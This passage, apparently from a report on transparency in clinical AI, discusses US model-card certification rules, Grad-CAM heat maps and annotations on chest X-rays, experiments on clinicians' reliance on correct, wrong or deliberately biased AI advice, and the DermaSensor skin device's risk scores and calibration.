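The United States required this kind of disclosure for a large class of tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies electronic record software. More than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. In January 2024, ONC published a final rule, HTI-1, that changed the certification requirements for decision support (ONC, 2024). Developers had to comply from 31 December 2024.

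HTI-1 requires a developer that supplies a predictive tool as part of certified software to provide detailed "source attributes", according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). These are facts about where the tool came from and how it performs. The agency also calls them a "model card", the machine-learning term for a short document that accompanies a trained model. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* describes their purpose as showing health organisations how developers built, trained and validated a tool. The government hoped clinical users could use them to judge whether an algorithm was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. A sepsis model that comes with a hospital's record system would probably be covered by the requirement.

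The requirement may not last. On 29 December 2025 the agency, now called ASTP/ONC, proposed a rule called HTI-5 that would drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven more. One revision would remove the model-card requirements completely. The public could comment until 27 February 2026, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). In late August 2026 ASTP/ONC still described HTI-5 as a proposed rule. Holland & Knight (2026) expects the removal to take effect as soon as the agency publishes a final version. Drummond, which tests software for certification, has warned developers not to remove the disclosures in anticipation.

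The agency says that the criteria it wants to cut or reduce cover well-established functions, duplicate other rules or impede innovation, and that the changes would lower costs for developers and health care providers. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, for model cards in particular it cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. But Mondaq's *HHS proposes rule to deregulate health IT and advance AI interoperability* notes that these requirements, though narrow, were among the few federal safeguards for transparency in health care AI.

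The argument about duplication has some merit for sepsis alarms, because the FDA's guidance treats them as medical devices, which need labelling. The argument is weaker for predictive tools that the FDA leaves to the doctor's own review, because HTI-1 requires developers to supply some of the material for that review, while the FDA only recommends that they do so.

The argument about clinical utility is harder to answer, but it is also rather early to make, since the agency announced its proposal less than a year after developers had to comply. A model card could be useful if the people who buy the software open it, even if no doctor on a ward ever does. The agency would need to know what hospitals had done with the information before concluding that it was worthless.

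### Whether clinicians read the labels

There is little evidence that they do. Sendak and colleagues presented their label as a starting point for discussion and said that it needed rigorous testing. They were encouraged by "Drug Facts" boxes, short tables of a medicine's benefits and harms, which have been tested in several randomised trials. But a doctor responding to an alarm often has less time to read than someone looking up a medicine.

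*Accelerating health system innovation* describes how Duke went on to produce the sheets for its own machine-learning projects and collected comments from users of its sepsis tool. This shows that a hospital can keep such a system going, but not whether doctors make better decisions with the sheets.

The clinicians and AI experts interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* thought that doctors might ignore or misunderstand even essential information if it was badly presented or hard to reach. They wanted this information inside the software and available at all times, and they wanted developers to replace their jargon with statistical terms that doctors learn in training, such as false positives. One clinician said that a presentation works better if doctors can use the model the same day.

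Hospitals have not always acted on evidence of the model's weaknesses. The first Michigan study appeared in June 2021 and received a lot of press coverage. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model, while 95 had the new one. Some may have tested the original locally and found that it worked well enough, since performance varied so much between hospitals. Others may never have checked. A doctor in one of those hospitals would be answering for the model's alerts, quite possibly without having heard of weaknesses that had been public for four years.

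The most useful part of the label might fit in the alert itself. A doctor can read "At this hospital, about one in eight patients with this alert has sepsis" in a few seconds and act on it without knowing what an AUC is. To test this, a hospital could show the sentence on half of its wards and compare them with the rest on how quickly staff examine flagged patients, how many of those patients receive antibiotics they don't need, and how many cases of sepsis go untreated.

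## Marks and heat maps on chest X-rays

A label such as Duke's describes how a model performs across many patients. Image-reading software usually marks the image to explain a single diagnosis. A doctor might see the word "pneumonia" with an arrow pointing at the lower right lung, or a patch of colour over it. Hospital doctors with little training in radiology often have to read chest X-rays themselves at night and at weekends. These doctors could benefit most from the marks, but they are also the least able to tell when a mark is in the wrong place.

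### How software marks an image

An annotation is an arrow, box or outline that marks a finding. Software that searches for abnormalities, such as the aneurysm detector in Kim and colleagues' experiment, locates them as part of its answer. Developers usually train it on images in which experts have marked the abnormality. An arrow from such a program amounts to a claim that the patient has something abnormal at that spot, and the doctor can look there and judge for herself.

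Heat maps usually come from networks that never learned to mark anything. Developers train these networks on whole images labelled with a diagnosis, and the output is only a score for each disease. A further calculation then estimates which parts of the image the score depended on. A common method, called Grad-CAM, works like this:

1. The network passes the X-ray through many layers of small filters. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the image one learned pattern appears.
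2. The program calculates how much the pneumonia score would rise or fall if the values in each grid went up slightly. The average effect becomes that grid's weight.
3. At every position, the program multiplies each grid's value by its weight and adds up the results.
4. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it, often with red for the highest totals.

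With A standing for a grid's value at one position and w for its weight, the calculation is:

heat = the larger of 0 and (w1 × A1 + w2 × A2 + …)

Suppose there are only two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At a spot in the lower lung their values are 3 and 1, so the heat is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, and the spot lights up. At a spot over the heart the values are 0 and 4, so the heat is −0.8, which the program sets to zero. That spot counted against pneumonia, but on the screen it looks the same as a spot that made no difference.

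The heat map is also blurrier than it looks. In many common networks the last grid has only 7 by 7 cells, so on an X-ray 35 centimetres wide each cell covers a square about 5 centimetres across. *PulmoX-Net*, which presents a network for chest X-rays, cautions that such a map gives only a coarse location and does not outline the disease.

A heat map shows roughly where the image affected the score, but not why. A red patch over the heart could appear because the heart is enlarged or because the patient has a pacemaker. MYCIN could at least print the rule it had used, but a heat map includes nothing comparable. A heat map also doesn't show whether the diagnosis is right, since the program can draw one for any score, including a wrong score.

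Even an odd-looking heat map may not mean that the diagnosis is wrong. Clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, all for X-rays that the network had classified correctly. In 93 of them the colour fell at least partly on the lungs or chest, but in nine the reviewers saw signs that the network had responded to artefacts in the image. A doctor who rejected every diagnosis with a suspicious map would have rejected nine correct ones. The review included no wrong diagnoses, so it cannot show whether their maps look stranger.

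### Arrows on correct advice

The easiest test for an annotation is one where the advice is always right. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues ran this test online in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) and analysed the answers of 222 physicians in the United States and Canada. Just under half were radiologists. The others worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often read chest X-rays but have much less training in it.

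Each physician received a brief history, an X-ray, and written advice giving the findings and a diagnosis for each of eight patients. For half of the patients, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area that had determined the diagnosis. The researchers told some physicians that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, but a senior radiologist on the team had prepared all of it, including the arrows. The analysis covers six of the eight patients, because one had a normal X-ray with nothing to mark and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

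Arrows raised the accuracy of the internal medicine and emergency physicians by 5.66% (p = 0.042, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if arrows had no effect). The radiologists gained 3.41%, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.120). When the advice had arrows and was labeled as coming from an AI, the internal medicine and emergency physicians reached 86.8% accuracy. This was close to the 88.0% that radiologists scored when the advice had no arrows and they thought it came from a colleague.

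This is encouraging for non-specialists, but it doesn't show that arrows help them more than they help radiologists. The two gains are fairly close, and a result can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even if the true effects are the same. The radiologists also had less room to improve. On the hardest case, the arrows also seemed to help radiologists considerably.

The measure of accuracy is a bigger problem. The researchers asked physicians whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis, and because every suggestion was correct, they counted agreement as a correct answer. A physician who agreed with every suggestion without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped physicians see the abnormality or just made the advice more persuasive.

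Two other results suggest that persuasion played some part. Across the whole sample, physicians scored higher when they thought the same advice came from an AI. That belief can't help anyone see a collapsed lung, so it must have made them more willing to agree. The arrows also barely changed the physicians' confidence. If the arrows had let them see the problem for themselves, they would probably have felt surer of the diagnosis, and Gaube and colleagues were surprised that they didn't.

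### Wrong advice about the same X-rays

An earlier experiment with the same materials shows why agreement is a poor substitute for judgement. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave each of 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency physicians correct advice on six patients and wrong advice on two, without any arrows. The wrong advice included plausible supporting findings.

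Among the internal and emergency physicians, 42% gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and only 17% rejected all the wrong advice. Among the radiologists, both figures were 28%. Whether the physicians thought the advice came from an AI or a colleague did not affect their accuracy. The radiologists rated the wrong advice much lower than the correct advice, while the others rated it only slightly lower. Both groups felt less confident about their wrong diagnoses, so many may have had doubts they didn't act on.

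Gaube and colleagues compared the two experiments in 2023. Physicians given correct advice without arrows had performed about equally well in both, so the researchers inferred that those in the later experiment would also have followed wrong advice. That seems likely, but neither experiment combined arrows with wrong advice, so they cannot show whether an arrow would have made the errors easier to catch or more convincing.

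There are reasons to expect either. Readers of chest X-rays often miss abnormalities behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs, and an arrow would direct a non-radiologist somewhere she might never have checked. If nothing is there, she may notice. However, one of the eight cases was hard partly because overlapping ribs can look like a nodule, a small round growth. If an arrow pointed at such a shadow, she would check the spot and still be wrong, because she would see only that something was there that looked like a nodule.

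### A box on the image or an example beside it

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues did test marks with wrong advice, in a 2022 experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024. They showed the same eight cases to 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. This time the physicians had to open the X-ray before they saw the supposed AI's advice, which was wrong in two of the eight cases.

Half of the design concerned how the AI's diagnosis was explained. Some physicians saw a box on the patient's X-ray around the area that supported the diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. Radiologists on the team prepared both kinds of explanation.

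| Advice | Physicians' accuracy with a box | Physicians' accuracy with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians were clearly more accurate with boxes than with examples when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the difference was too small to support a conclusion, and with only two such cases per physician, the experiment might have missed a real one. Six of the eight suggestions were correct, so the percentages, taken at face value, give an overall accuracy of about 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with examples. Boxes would give higher overall accuracy whenever the system was right more than a quarter of the time, so a hospital that cared only about average accuracy should prefer them.

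A doctor who must answer for the individual case may be less impressed, because with both kinds of explanation, about three quarters of the answers were wrong when the advice was wrong. The researchers also measured how quickly physicians agreed with the AI, and treated quick agreement as a sign that physicians were relying on the advice without verifying it. Boxes made quick agreement more likely, whether the advice was correct or wrong. The physicians who saw boxes did not rate the advice as significantly more useful, so they apparently did not notice the effect. A developer would probably not discover it by asking users whether the boxes had influenced them.

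The AI also stated a confidence for each diagnosis, between 65% and 94%. When the advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with a box than with an example only if the stated confidence was high, while radiologists did better with a box only if it was low. One explanation is that radiologists can use a vague hint on a difficult image, while non-radiologists need a clear hint. But the researchers also drew tighter boxes for the high-confidence cases, to imitate a realistic system, so the non-radiologists may have responded to the number, the tighter box or both.

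The experiment had no group that saw the diagnosis without an explanation. Boxes worked better than examples when the AI's advice was correct, but the experiment can't show whether either worked better than the diagnosis alone. In RSNA's press release, Paul Yi, one of the study's two senior authors, advised developers to consider carefully how the form of an explanation might affect reliance on the AI.

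### Heat maps from a deliberately biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the most direct test of whether doctors can use an explanation to catch a faulty model. The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states who treated hospital patients. They were the sort of people who might use such software on a ward, though none were radiologists or family doctors.

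The patients in the test had acute respiratory failure, meaning their lungs could not supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Participants read each patient's symptoms, examination and laboratory results and looked at the chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. They judged two patients without AI, as a baseline, and then six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a biased model made them for the other three. The researchers randomly chose which participants would also see heat maps.

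According to the trial's registration, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, the researchers used three biases, and each participant met one of them:

- The model rated pneumonia as highly likely in every patient aged 80 or over.
- The model rated heart failure as highly likely in every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity.
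- The model rated COPD as highly likely whenever the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter.

The researchers meant the faults to be visible on the heat maps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes two of the maps. On the map from the standard model, the colour covers part of a lung with pneumonia. The other map comes from a model that the researchers trained to recognise age but presented to participants as a pneumonia detector. Its colour covers the collarbones, ribs and spine, where bone density indicates a patient's age. A clinician doesn't need to be a radiologist to know that pneumonia isn't diagnosed from these bones.

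Participants had an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. The table adds the reported changes to that baseline.

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (up 2.9 points) | 77.4% (up 4.4 points) |
| Biased | 61.7% (down 11.3 points) | 63.9% (down 9.1 points) |

The biased model harmed diagnosis far more than the standard model helped it. Heat maps recovered only an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. They may therefore have done nothing or repaired part of the damage, but a full recovery is very unlikely. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that participants diagnosed diseases the patients did not have, as one would expect with a model that rated pneumonia as likely in every 80-year-old.

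Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice such obvious faults and ignore the predictions, but "this was surprisingly not the case." She argues that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A clinician who thinks the colour is decoration, or that it marks the disease, will not realise that colour on a collarbone means the model has used the wrong evidence.

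Blackman and Veerapen doubt that explanations can help people who lack the knowledge to judge them. The clinicians in this experiment knew enough about lungs and bones to reject the biased model's grounds, but they may have lacked practice in reading heat maps. A hospital could presumably teach that skill, though the experiment did not test whether teaching would help. The experiment was an online survey, its participants were younger than the average clinician, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

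A heat map that highlights the collarbones could, like a printed warning, make a doctor's error harder to excuse in court, even though such images gave the clinicians in the experiment very little help. Jabbour's group has since tested another safeguard, a model that withholds doubtful predictions, in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025).

### False reasons for insulin doses

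In the Michigan experiment, the heat maps gave a fair picture of how a bad model worked. A program can also give sound advice with an explanation that misrepresents how it reached that advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a program that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. The study concerns treatment and uses no images, but unlike the X-ray experiments, it includes an explanation that the researchers deliberately made false.

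The program lists the ten items that most affected a dose, such as an earlier blood glucose reading, and shows how much each raised or lowered it. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, first on their own, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with those of three specialists.

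| | No AI | Recommended dose | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Clinicians' confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The small improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Most of the gain from the full system came from the four junior clinicians, who had one to three years' experience. The four senior clinicians hardly became more accurate, but their confidence also rose.

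For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations so that the program attributed effects to the wrong items. For example, a high glucose reading might have appeared as a reason to give less insulin. Experts checked that none of the shuffled items made medical sense, even in rare situations. The researchers did not warn the clinicians. The explanations became less helpful and in some cases harmful, especially for the junior clinicians.

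The researchers measured benefit with a score that combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, and counted a loss of confidence as a harm. A junior doctor who read a nonsensical reason and sensibly became less sure of the dose would have scored badly. The published score doesn't separate this from being talked into a worse dose, so it doesn't establish that inexperienced doctors believe whatever explanation they see. The test also involved only eight clinicians and ten cases. It does suggest that explanations affect the people who read them, so a poor one can spoil good advice.

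A doctor who sees heat-map colour on a collarbone, or a high glucose reading listed as a reason for less insulin, can't tell whether the program's reasoning is faulty or the explanation of it is inaccurate. She has good reason to distrust the display, but she doesn't know whether the advice is wrong.

### Whether heat maps help doctors or only reassure them

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, had already argued against relying on such explanations when a doctor has to decide about one patient. They think current methods are unlikely to build trust, make the AI's decisions transparent or reduce bias in that situation, as people hope they will. They would rather have developers validate their systems thoroughly, a position close to that of London and other defenders of accurate but opaque systems. Marzyeh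 Ghassemi also worked with Gaube on both experiments, including the one in which arrows seemed to help.

Babic and colleagues criticize explanations that a second calculation produces after a network has reached its answer. They call the result "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. The doctor feels that she understands the system better but has learned little about how it works. A heat map encourages this because it doesn't show why the network reached its answer, and a doctor can easily supply her own reason. For example, she sees a hazy area of lung under the colour, assumes that the network responded to the haze, and takes its answer as confirmation.

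In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) revisit such criticisms and defend explanations. For a non-specialist, the best defence is probably that a mark can be useful without showing how the network reached its result, as long as it directs her to something she can check, such as a faint line at the top of a lung that might be the edge of a collapse. She can enlarge the line, compare it with the other side, or ask a radiologist about it.

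The experiments partly support each side. The gains from adding arrows and boxes to correct advice fit the defence, although in Gaube's experiment they may partly reflect persuasion. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of software that works out how far a cancer has spread, also supports the defence. One type of explanation let radiologists, who are specialists and know what a lesion should look like, catch errors by checking individual lesions. But it didn't help them evaluate how the software had combined the lesions into a stage.

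The Michigan experiment is the best evidence for the critics, because the heat maps failed to protect clinicians even when the fault was obvious. The critics can also cite the quick agreement that boxes produced and the rise in confidence among senior clinicians whose insulin doses hardly improved. False marks also swayed Kim's least experienced radiologists, even though they could inspect them. A mark also can't help with an abnormality that the software has missed.

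On balance, the defence works better for annotations than for heat maps. An arrow points the doctor to a finding in the patient, which she has been trained to judge, even if she isn't very good at judging this kind. A heat map shows her which pixels influenced the network's output, and she has had no training in judging that. Developers often show both annotations and heat maps as highlighted areas, so a doctor who doesn't know which she is looking at may mistake the pixels that influenced the network for the location of a disease.

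The chest X-ray experiments all date from before 2025. Better AI since then makes wrong advice rarer, but doesn't by itself make it easier to recognise. In most of these experiments, radiologists had written the advice anyway. Reviews published in 2026 report similarly mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. The review also found cases in which an explanation of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust, as a good explanation should.

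*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only about one in six of the studies it covered as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. Nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

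Many of the studies measure trust instead, and their results are more favorable to explanations. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a 2024 review, found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of the seven imaging studies it covered. But higher trust doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians rely on the AI appropriately, as Prinster's experiment with boxes showed.

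Heat maps are better established as a way to find faults in a model before any doctor sees the maps. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases. *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images* describes pneumonia models whose heat maps showed the greatest activity outside the lungs. One possible cause is that a hospital used a particular X-ray machine for patients who were less likely to have the disease, so the network could learn to recognise the machine. Such a model can do well in the developer's own tests, where the same machines appear, but badly at another hospital. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* points out that this kind of fault would never show up in the usual accuracy figures.

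Unlike a doctor on a ward, an auditor knows how the program calculates the colours and has time to compare hundreds of maps. Colour on one patient's collarbone might be a quirk of that image, but if it appears there in most patients over 80, something is wrong with the model. The auditor can then repeat the test with the bones masked out and see whether the scores change. The doctor needs the result of that work more than the individual maps. A developer could state it on the label in a sentence, for instance that the model's pneumonia scores rise with age even when the lungs are clear.

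## A skin cancer device for family doctors that reports a risk score

Developers use heat maps to try to show doctors why software reached its answer. They can also tell doctors how strongly the evidence points to disease, which doctors can use without following the software's reasoning. DermaSensor, a handheld device for checking suspicious spots on the skin, does this with a risk score. The FDA authorised it in January 2024 for doctors who are not dermatologists. Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc. · QZS · Jan 12, 2024 · General, Plastic Surgery* reproduces the agency's decision summary, which gives the number of cancers at each score, so anyone can work out what a score meant for a patient in the main study.

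### What the device measures and when doctors may use it

The doctor holds the tip of the device against the lesion. A lamp sends white light into the skin through an optical fibre, and a neighbouring fibre collects the light that scatters back. According to DermaSensor's *Clinical Compendium 2025* (2025), the pattern of this light depends on cell features such as the size of the nucleus. The device takes five recordings, and its algorithm compares the light at 47 wavelengths with patterns from known cancers. The doctor can't confirm the result by looking at the skin, just as she couldn't confirm the Mayo Clinic's ECG alert by looking at the tracing.

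The screen shows either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". With "Investigate Further", it also shows a similarity score from 1 to 10. A higher score means the signal looks more like those from malignant lesions.

The device is for patients aged 40 or over with a lesion that the doctor already suspects is melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma. It is meant to help her decide whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist. It is not meant for screening skin that doesn't worry her, for confirming a diagnosis or as the only basis for one. The company has not tested it on rarer skin cancers, on scars, on the palms or soles, or under the nails. In a usability test, 15 primary care doctors and 15 nurses and physician assistants could all identify the permitted uses and the contraindications, but the test didn't show whether they would keep to those limits in a busy clinic.

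### The pivotal study

*Primary Care Physician Use of Elastic Scattering Spectroscopy on Skin Lesions* (Merry, Croghan and colleagues, 2025) reports the main study behind the authorisation. Thirty primary care doctors at 22 clinics in the United States and Australia scanned 1,579 lesions they suspected were cancer. They assessed the lesions without seeing the device's results and took a biopsy of every one. The counts below follow from the figures in the FDA's decision summary.

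| Device's result | Cancer | No cancer | All | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate Further | 214 | 1,074 | 1,288 | 16.6% |
| Monitor | 10 | 281 | 291 | 3.4% |
| All lesions | 224 | 1,355 | 1,579 | 14.2% |

The device had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 20.7%, compared with 83.0% and 54.2% for doctors judging the same lesions. Much of this difference arises because the device flagged more lesions overall, including four out of five harmless ones. The FDA estimates that if the doctors had flagged enough lesions to catch 95.5% of the cancers too, they would have cleared only 9.0% of the harmless lesions. By this estimate, the device was better than the doctors at the same sensitivity, though neither cleared many harmless lesions.

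The "cancer" column includes 19 moles with severely abnormal cells, which the FDA grouped with melanoma. The device flagged 172 of the 176 basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas, but only 24 of the 29 melanomas, the most dangerous of the three cancers. The "96% sensitivity" in the company's compendium is accurate for skin cancer as a whole, but a doctor worried about melanoma would want to know the lower figure for melanoma.

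### How the device changed referrals

The pivotal study shows how the device performed on its own. In three further studies, primary care doctors looked at photographs and patient details on a screen and decided whether to refer each patient, with and without the device's result.

| Study | Cancers referred, without and with device | Harmless lesions not referred, without and with device |
|---|---|---|
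| 108 doctors, 50 lesions of all types | 82.0%, 91.4% | 44.2%, 32.4% |
| 77 doctors, 136 mostly pigmented lesions | 80.5%, 86.3% | 45.7%, 35.1% |
| 118 doctors, 100 lesions suggestive of melanoma | 73.7%, 81.8% | 44.2%, 38.6% |

In every study, doctors referred more cancers and more harmless lesions with the device. DermaSensor describes the first row as a 52% cut in missed cancers, because the share that doctors failed to refer fell from 18.0% to 8.6%. The increase in harmless referrals looks small in that study, where half the lesions were cancers. If the same changes applied to 1,000 lesions like those in the pivotal study, doctors would refer about 13 more cancers and 100 more harmless lesions. The extra referrals may well be worthwhile, since a missed melanoma can kill and a needless referral usually takes time and causes worry. But where dermatologists have long waiting lists, the extra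 referrals also delay other patients.

The company's compendium also suggests that the device could spare 20.7% of suspicious lesions from further evaluation. That figure is the share of harmless lesions that the device cleared in a study in which doctors biopsied every lesion. Family doctors using their own judgement already leave nearly half of harmless lesions unreferred, and in these experiments the device lowered that share.

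The 77 doctors in the pigmented-lesion study made a decision before they saw the device's result, so the researchers could count how often they changed their minds. According to the FDA's summary, doctors switched to referring a cancer 248 times after seeing the result, and switched to not referring one 49 times. Wrong advice similarly changed correct diagnoses in Micocci's experiment with family doctors. These counts leave out the harmless lesions, for which the drop in specificity works out to roughly 550 more needless referrals across all the doctors' decisions.

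The share of doctors reporting high confidence in their decisions also rose, from 36.8% to 53.4%, in the study of 108 doctors later published as *DERM-SUCCESS FDA Pivotal Study* (Ferris, Jaklitsch and colleagues, 2025).

### What the score adds for two patients

A doctor learns very little from an "Investigate Further" result alone. In the pivotal study, 14.2% of all the lesions were cancers, compared with 16.6% of those with this result. Among lesions with this result, the risk score separates cancers from benign lesions much better.

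Suppose two patients over 40 each have a skin mark that worries their family doctor. The device reports "Investigate Further" for both, but it gives one mark a score of 2 and the other a score of 10.

| | Score of 2 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Investigate Further | Investigate Further |
| Lesions in the study with this score | 213 | 62 |
| Cancers among them | 7 | 38 |
| Positive predictive value | 3.3% | 61.3% |
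| Range consistent with the data | 1.5% to 7% | 48.3% to 72.9% |
| Effect on the odds of cancer | Divided by about 5 | Multiplied by nearly 10 |

The last row compares how often cancers and harmless lesions received each score. A score of 10 went to 17% of the cancers and 1.8% of the harmless lesions, so it raises the odds of cancer nearly tenfold. A score of 2 went to 3.1% of the cancers and 15.2% of the harmless lesions, so it lowers the odds.

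A score of 10 gives the doctor a good reason to telephone the dermatologist and ask for an early appointment. But a patient with a score of 2 is less likely to have cancer than she was before the scan, even though the device recommends investigating. Her risk is about the same as that of a patient with a "Monitor" result. The other scores from 1 to 5 also meant a lower risk than before the scan. Each score in that range had a predictive value below 14.2%, and together they made up almost two thirds of all the "Investigate Further" results. A doctor who saw only the recommendation would take all of these results as a reason for more concern.

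She still has to combine the score with what she knows about the patient. If a mole has been growing and bleeding, and she thinks the chance of cancer is about 50%, a score of 2 would lower it to roughly 17%, which is still high enough to justify a referral. The calculation assumes that the score and her own impression are independent, which is probably not quite true.

If the doctor doesn't refer a patient with a score of 2, she also has to defend overruling a recommendation to investigate. A published predictive value for each score would help her, much as the false-alarm rate helped the radiologist in Bernstein's brain-bleed story.

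### Why the number needs careful reading

Like Epic's sepsis score, the device's score ranks patients but is not a probability. In the pivotal study, a score of 5 out of 10 meant an 11.7% risk, though a doctor might reasonably read it as 50%. A score of 8 meant a 25.7% risk, slightly lower than the risk at a score of 7.

The score is also unstable. The researchers had doctors scan 64 lesions several times. For scores from 1 to 8, a repeat scan gave the same number less than 37.5% of the time. A score of 10 was repeated 62.5% of the time, and a "Monitor" result 46% of the time. A patient with a score of 2 might have scored 4 on another scan, or might have had no score at all. The FDA describes the score's repeatability as low, but accepted it in light of the clinical results and had the information included in the labelling.

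Grouping the scores makes them more dependable. DermaSensor gives a predictive value of 6% for scores of 1 to 3, 18% for 4 to 7 and 40% for 8 to 10. For a score in the highest group, displaying "about 40 in 100 suspicious lesions with a score like this were cancer" would be more informative to a family doctor than the score alone, and would not imply precision that the device lacks. The device could also withhold an opinion when the result is too uncertain.

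Nobody has shown that doctors use the score well. All three experiments compared doctors who had the device's output with doctors who didn't, and none compared doctors who saw the score with doctors who saw only the recommendation. So the results can't show whether a score of 2 reassured doctors or a score of 10 made them act faster.

### Checking the score on new patients

Researchers check calibration by grouping patients with similar predicted risks and comparing the average prediction in each group with the share who turn out to have the disease. DermaSensor's score is not itself a percentage risk, but the frequencies from the pivotal study can serve as predictions for other patients.

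A small study allows a rough check. *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device for triage* (Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested the device on 150 lesions that patients at dermatology clinics had pointed out themselves. The observed counts below follow from the results in DermaSensor's compendium.

| Device's result | Predicted from the pivotal study | Observed at the dermatology clinics |
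|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 3.4% | 0 of 12 |
| Score 1 to 6 | 9.2% | 3 of 77 (3.9%) |
| Score 7 to 10 | 35.9% | 19 of 61 (31.1%) |

The predictions add up to about 29 cancers, but there were 22. Higher scores still went with higher risk, and a difference of this size could be due to chance. It would take several hundred more patients to tell whether the predictions are really too high.

The two groups of patients here had almost the same proportion of cancers, and the predictions are less likely to hold where that proportion differs. In *Elastic Scattering Spectroscopy on Patient-Selected Lesions Concerning for Skin Cancer*, Tepedino, Baltazar and colleagues studied 155 lesions that worried patients in primary care, and only 10 were malignant. If a score of 10 multiplied the odds of cancer by the same amount there as in the pivotal study, the risk would be 40% instead of 61%.

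Even this correction may not be enough, because the device can perform differently on a different mix of lesions. In Tepedino's study it cleared 61% of the harmless lesions, compared with 21% in the pivotal study, presumably because many of those in Tepedino's study looked less like cancer. If the lower cancer rate were the only difference, about 8% of the flagged lesions would be expected to be malignant. The actual share was about 14%, though that figure is rough with only ten cancers.

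Doctors can also underestimate the risk if they apply the primary care figures to more suspicious lesions. *Multicenter prospective blinded melanoma detection study* (Hartman, Trepanowski and colleagues, 2023) tested the device on lesions that dermatologists already found worrying. In that study, lesions that scored 1 to 3 had a 10% chance of being melanoma, whereas in primary care they had a 6% chance of being any of the three cancers. The FDA warns that its table of predictive values shows only that risk rises with the score, and does not predict the risk in ordinary clinical use. A Model Facts label with results from the doctor's own clinic would be a better guide, but a family practice would need years to see enough cancers to produce them.

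### What the studies covered on darker skin

The studies describe skin tone by Fitzpatrick phototype, a scale from I (always burns, never tans) to VI (never burns). DermaSensor's compendium reports a sensitivity of 96.5% for types I to III and 92.2% for types IV to VI, and concludes that the device works consistently across skin types.

The evidence is thinner than this suggests. Of the 1,005 patients in the pivotal study, 276 had skin types IV to VI, but 976 described themselves as white and only seven as Black or African American. Most of the patients in the darker group were therefore white people who tan easily. Only 18 patients had type VI. The FDA's summary lists eight people with type V and three with type VI in the algorithm's training data, and the skin type of about a third was unknown.

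The numbers for melanoma are even smaller, with only 12 melanomas or severely abnormal moles among patients with skin types IV to VI. The device flagged ten and the doctors identified eight, which the FDA took as a sign that the device was no worse than the doctors. The studies also excluded the palms, the soles and the skin under the nails, which account for a larger share of melanomas in dark-skinned people than in light-skinned people.

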